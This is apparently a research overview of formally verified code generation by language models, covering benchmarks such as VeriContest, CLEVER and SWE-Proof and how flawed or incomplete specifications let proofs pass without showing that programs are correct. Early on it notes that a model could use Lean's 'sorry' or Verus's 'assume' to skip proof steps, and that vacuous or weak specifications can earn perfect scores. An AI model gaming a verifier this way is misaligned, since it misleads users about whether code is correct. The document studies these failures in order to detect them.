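A verifier's rejection doesn't show that a program is wrong. According to *VERINA* (2025), a benchmark of verified programming in Lean, Dafny and Verus search for proofs automatically but can fail on complex properties, and the language model then has to add intermediate steps. In Lean, the language model usually has to construct the proof itself. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 4.8 had already fixed a bug correctly when Nagini, a verifier for Python, twice rejected its formal model. Both rejections concerned how permission to read a field was stated.

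Most verifiers also let an author skip a proof step. Lean has the placeholder `sorry`, and Verus has `assume`. A model could use `assume` in the middle of the program to state without proof that all numbers are non-negative. These shortcuts are easy to detect automatically, and Xie and colleagues ran Verus with a setting that forbids them.

### A valid proof of the wrong claim

A checker prevents a proof from relying on an unstated condition, but the specification can still include a condition that the task doesn't guarantee. Suppose the task allows negative numbers and a model writes "requires every number in the list is at least 0". The checker accepts the proof because it is valid for lists without negative numbers, but the program still fails on some lists that the task allows. The checker can't detect this error because it has no access to the task. A reader can find it by comparing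 one line with the task's limits, which is much easier than finding a gap in an argument.

The task's samples are more useful for checking the specification than for testing the program. The sliding window passes all three samples of the version with negative numbers, but one of them, [2, −1, 2], violates the precondition.

Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, recommend measuring separately whether a specification accepts the inputs it should. They illustrate this with the task of returning any whole number y greater than x:

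| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | y > x | all | all | all |
| none | y ≥ x | all | half | all |
| none | y = x + 1 | half | all | all |
| x > 0 | y > x | all | all | one third |
| impossible to satisfy | y > x | all | all | none |

Tests of the outputs alone give the last two specifications a perfect score. A verifier would accept any program under the impossible precondition, because there is no input on which the program has to be right. Nair and colleagues wrote these examples themselves and did not measure how often models make such mistakes.

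A postcondition can also be too weak. A sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order accepts a program that always returns an empty list, since an empty list is in order. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same elements as the input, each the same number of times.

People also write wrong specifications. CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 short programming tasks in Lean, includes a reference specification for the area of a triangle. It was presumably meant to require an area of 0 if the base is 0, and otherwise to require that twice the area divided by the base equal the height. As written, both requirements apply only when the base is 0, so a program could return 999 for a base of 2 and a height of 3 and still satisfy the specification. GPT-5.6 Sol's own specification for the task correctly required an area of 3.

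In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had three coding agents audit the CLEVER benchmark and found 80 of its 161 reference specifications arguably wrong. CLEVER's developers accepted every finding. Slips in writing Lean accounted for 48 of the errors. The most common, in 15 tasks, was writing "P and Q" where "if P, then Q" was needed.

The agents still proved programs correct against many of these flawed specifications: 34 for Claude Opus 4.6, 33 for GPT-5.4 and 24 for Kimi K2.5. Some of those programs may do what the task asks, but the proofs don't establish that they do.

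### How well models write specifications and proofs

*VeriContest* separates the skills involved. For 1,006 contest problems, Xie and colleagues gave ten models one attempt at each part of the work. GPT-5.5 had the best overall result:

| Task for GPT-5.5 | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write a program | 97.51% |
| Write a specification | 57.16% |
| Prove a given program correct against a given specification | 13.82% |
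| Write the program, specification and proof | 6.76% |

The proof rate is low partly because the model got no feedback. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% when it could read the verifier's error messages and revise its proof up to ten times.

Some of the specification failures may be harmless. The benchmark requires a precondition to be equivalent to the reference, so "at least 0" counts as wrong if the task guarantees numbers between 1 and 10,000. A proof that assumes only the looser precondition would establish more than the task requires.

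Agents that can use Lean while they work do much better, at least on simpler tasks. In CLEVER's original evaluation, the best systems completed the whole process for one of 161 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 59 in the audit by Sosso and colleagues. CLEVER requires a proof that the model's specification is equivalent to the reference, so a correct specification fails if the reference is wrong. When the auditors instead accepted any defensible specification and excluded four impossible tasks, Claude succeeded on 151 of 157 (96.2%). This figure depends heavily on the agent's judgement of which specifications were defensible, though the auditors inspected its work. The tasks are also single functions adapted from a well-known benchmark.

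A weakness of the equivalence test is that it counts two specifications as equivalent if no program can satisfy either one, even if they have nothing else in common. Claude passed the test this way on two flawed tasks.

The newest figure for VERINA comes from Nair and colleagues, who had GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for its 189 tasks under four set-ups. In the best set-up, 95 specifications accepted all the right outputs and rejected all the wrong ones in a small set of tests. This is a lower bound, and the true share could be well above half, since many of the other specifications failed because of problems in the evaluation software or had no clear result.

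Other benchmarks provide the specification. *VeriContest* reports that *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) has 12,504 tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the benchmark's central task as completing a file that already contains an initial specification. A high score would show that a model can write verified programs, but not that it can work out what a program should do.

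In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) had four models write specifications for 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python, then write programs to meet them. In the basic set-up, 71% of the programs passed the verifier, but only about 44% of all programs both passed and had a specification that covered the whole task. So more than a third of the verified programs were proved correct only against an incomplete specification.

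Improving the proofs alone didn't solve this. Using the verifier's error messages, DeepSeek V3.2 increased its verified C programs from 34 to 60 out of 100, but only three of the 26 additional programs had a complete specification. A more complete specification can also be harder to prove. When Kimi-K2.7-Code wrote more thorough specifications for Rust, its verified programs fell from 91 to 60. A developer who measures only how many programs verify would therefore favour less thorough specifications. With both thorough specifications and repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 65.5% of all problems, the best result in the study.

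*From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) reports a similar level on LiveCodeBench problems. A workflow with repeated repairs raised the share of programs that both verified and matched the requirement from 6.5% to 58.7%.

AI agents now complete very large machine-checked proofs in mathematics, including one of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic describes in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). A formal statement can be wrong in mathematics too. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that an accepted proof shows that a formal statement follows from the declared axioms, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. Many mathematicians know what the statement of a famous theorem should say, but a new program usually needs a new specification, and perhaps only one person knows what it should require.

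### Verified fixes for real software

SWE-Proof, released in September 2026, applies formal verification to bugs and feature requests in large Python projects. Ma and colleagues started with 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with hidden tests and a known fix for each issue. An agent that could see the fix and the tests wrote a specification for the functions that needed to change. For other functions that the fix relies on, the agent wrote *axioms*, or assumptions about what those functions do, and compared them with the real functions on many inputs.

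An issue entered the benchmark only if the verifier accepted a formal version of the fixed code and rejected a formal version of the original code. Language models then checked each specification by looking for a wrong program that satisfied it or an input on which it did not match the repaired software's behavior. Only tests and these audits, rather than a proof, show that the formal version corresponds to the Python code that runs.

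The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 different kinds of help. The table shows the range of results across three verifiers. To count in the last column, a result must also include a verified program that matches the submitted fix.

| What the agent received or did | Passed hidden tests | Passed tests and verified |
|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 85.0% | not applicable |
| Wrote its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
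| Learned which functions to change | 88.2% | not applicable |
| Learned this and wrote its own specification | not tested | 89.6–92.0% |
| Received a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

Agents given only the issue did no better when they wrote a specification, and Ma and colleagues conclude that self-written specifications don't help. The fourth row suggests an exception, because agents that knew which functions to change did 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points better when they also wrote and verified a specification, even though the scoring was stricter. Perhaps knowing which functions to change helped them write better specifications.

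The gain from a correct specification was much larger, but some of it may have come from extra information rather than proof. The specification writers had seen the hidden tests, and some issues don't mention the behaviour those tests check. In one scikit-learn issue, the tests require a threshold of infinity, while the public description proposes limiting thresholds to at most 1. A correct specification has to reveal the answer in such cases. A version written in structured English raised the test score further, to 97.8%.

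The study also measured how much the tests miss. Of the 425 fixes that passed with only the issue, an auditor found inputs on which 134 (32%) behaved differently from the known fix. The researchers report about a quarter because they divide by all 500 issues. The 32% could be too high, since an issue may allow several solutions and a difference from the known fix isn't always an error.

The same audit lowered the score for structured English from 97.8% to 80.0%, but formal verification hardly lowered the scores for formal specifications. The researchers take this as evidence that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. However, they checked the two groups differently. The verifier accepts any behaviour the specification allows, while the auditor looks for any difference from the known fix. Running the auditor on the formally verified fixes too would make the comparison fair.

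In a separate experiment, the agent's main task was to write the specification. Three language-model auditors judged whether each specification accepted all valid inputs, allowed the correct behaviour, excluded buggy programs, relied on true axioms and covered everything the issue required. Between 46.0% and 61.4% of specifications passed, depending on the verifier. Incomplete coverage of the issue was by far the most common fault, affecting 37.2% to 52.2% of specifications. No more than 5% excluded valid inputs.

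One of the study's examples shows how a proof can leave out what a fix is supposed to do. In Django, a web framework, a date form crashed if a user entered a year such as 1234567821345678. The existing code already handled ordinary invalid dates by returning the user's entries as text. Claude extended that code to cover very large numbers, so the form returned "1234567821345678-1-1", but the hidden tests require "0-0-0".

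Claude's specification had two outcomes: a valid date gives a formatted date, and anything else gives the fallback. It didn't define the fallback's text, so both Claude's fix and the right one satisfied it. Nagini accepted the proof on the first attempt. The correct specification treats very large numbers as a third case, which must give "0-0-0". The part of the issue printed by Ma and colleagues doesn't mention this text, so Claude may have had little chance of guessing it. In that run, 69 of the 500 submissions verified but failed the hidden tests.

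Specification errors were also common when the fix worked. Averaged over the verifiers, 50.5% of the specifications that agents wrote for successful fixes failed the audit, compared with 92.3% of those for unsuccessful fixes. An incomplete specification is therefore only a weak sign that the code is wrong.

### Cost, coverage and who reads the specification

The median *VeriContest* problem has 33 lines of code, 26 lines of specification and 94 lines of proof. Once the verifier has accepted the proof, nobody needs to read it, but someone should still read the specification, which is nearly as long as the program and in a less familiar notation. For real software, the specification can be longer than the code change. The median fix in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two, while the matching Lean file, with its specification, axioms and annotated code, has a median of 107 lines.

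Machine-checked proofs aren't practical for some tasks. Xie and colleagues left out problems that need decimal arithmetic or certain data structures, because Verus doesn't support them, and discarded any that an agent and an expert couldn't verify in about 40 minutes. When Ma and colleagues moved on to 266 larger issues, they couldn't write a useful specification for 22. Most of those 22 only involve renaming or moving code, which doesn't change what the program computes.

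Expert review alone is not a reliable check on specifications. In *VeriContest*, experts had reviewed every specification, but automatic tests that tried wrong outputs against the postconditions still found 60 that were incomplete. One of these, for a search problem, accepted the pair −9 and −8, although the answer should be a pair of positions, or −1 for both if the target is absent.

Trying to prove a program correct can also reveal a bad specification, but in the CLEVER audit, proof attempts exposed only about half of the flawed ones. Comparing the reference specification with one that an agent had written independently exposed most of them. With much less effort than a proof takes, a developer can check that the samples satisfy the precondition, that the postcondition rejects some deliberately wrong outputs, and that a separately written specification agrees with the first.

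### Justifications that people and tools check together

Many programs have requirements that no formal language captures well, and many users can't read a formal specification. In *Intelligent Coding Systems Should Write Programs with Justifications*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that coding systems should explain their programs in language that non-experts can follow, and that tools should be able to check each explanation against the code. Their example is a website that should accept only .png files as profile pictures. A program might test the file's name but save the file even if it isn't a .png. A model may call this program safe because it contains the test. Their proposed tool would trace what the program does after a file fails the test and find that this contradicts the model's explanation.

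The paper is a position statement without experiments. It suggests rewarding a model during training if its justification discusses the .png restriction, but the model could learn to mention the restriction every time, even when the program does not enforce it.

In *Abductive Vibe Coding*, Murphy, Babikian and Chechik (2026) propose justifying a program by dividing the claim that it is adequate into smaller claims that would together imply it. The model keeps dividing until each remaining claim is specific enough to check. Tools check the claims they can handle, along with the logical steps between claims. Everything else goes to the user as a checklist, and if every item is true, the program is adequate.

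For the sliding window, the checklist could be a single question: does the task guarantee that no number is negative? Given that guarantee, a tool could prove the rest.

The researchers' example is a program that flags suspicious bank accounts. One requirement is that its explanations must not accuse the customer or speculate, which no tool can verify directly. The justification divides this into two claims: that the program can output only seven particular phrases, and that none of them is accusatory or speculative. A tool can check the first claim by analysing the code, and the user can check the second by reading only seven phrases. Other items are much harder for the user to confirm, such as whether the weights for different risks follow good practice against money laundering, which takes an expert.

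Murphy and colleagues are still building the system and haven't evaluated it. Their example also contains a small specification error. The original request was for an integer risk score, but the formal version allows any real number, and the program rounds its score to two decimal places. A tool that checked the program against the formal version would accept a score of 4.25. The checklist includes a step where the user confirms that the formal version matches the request, but the user would catch the error only by comparing the two closely enough to notice that "integer" is missing.
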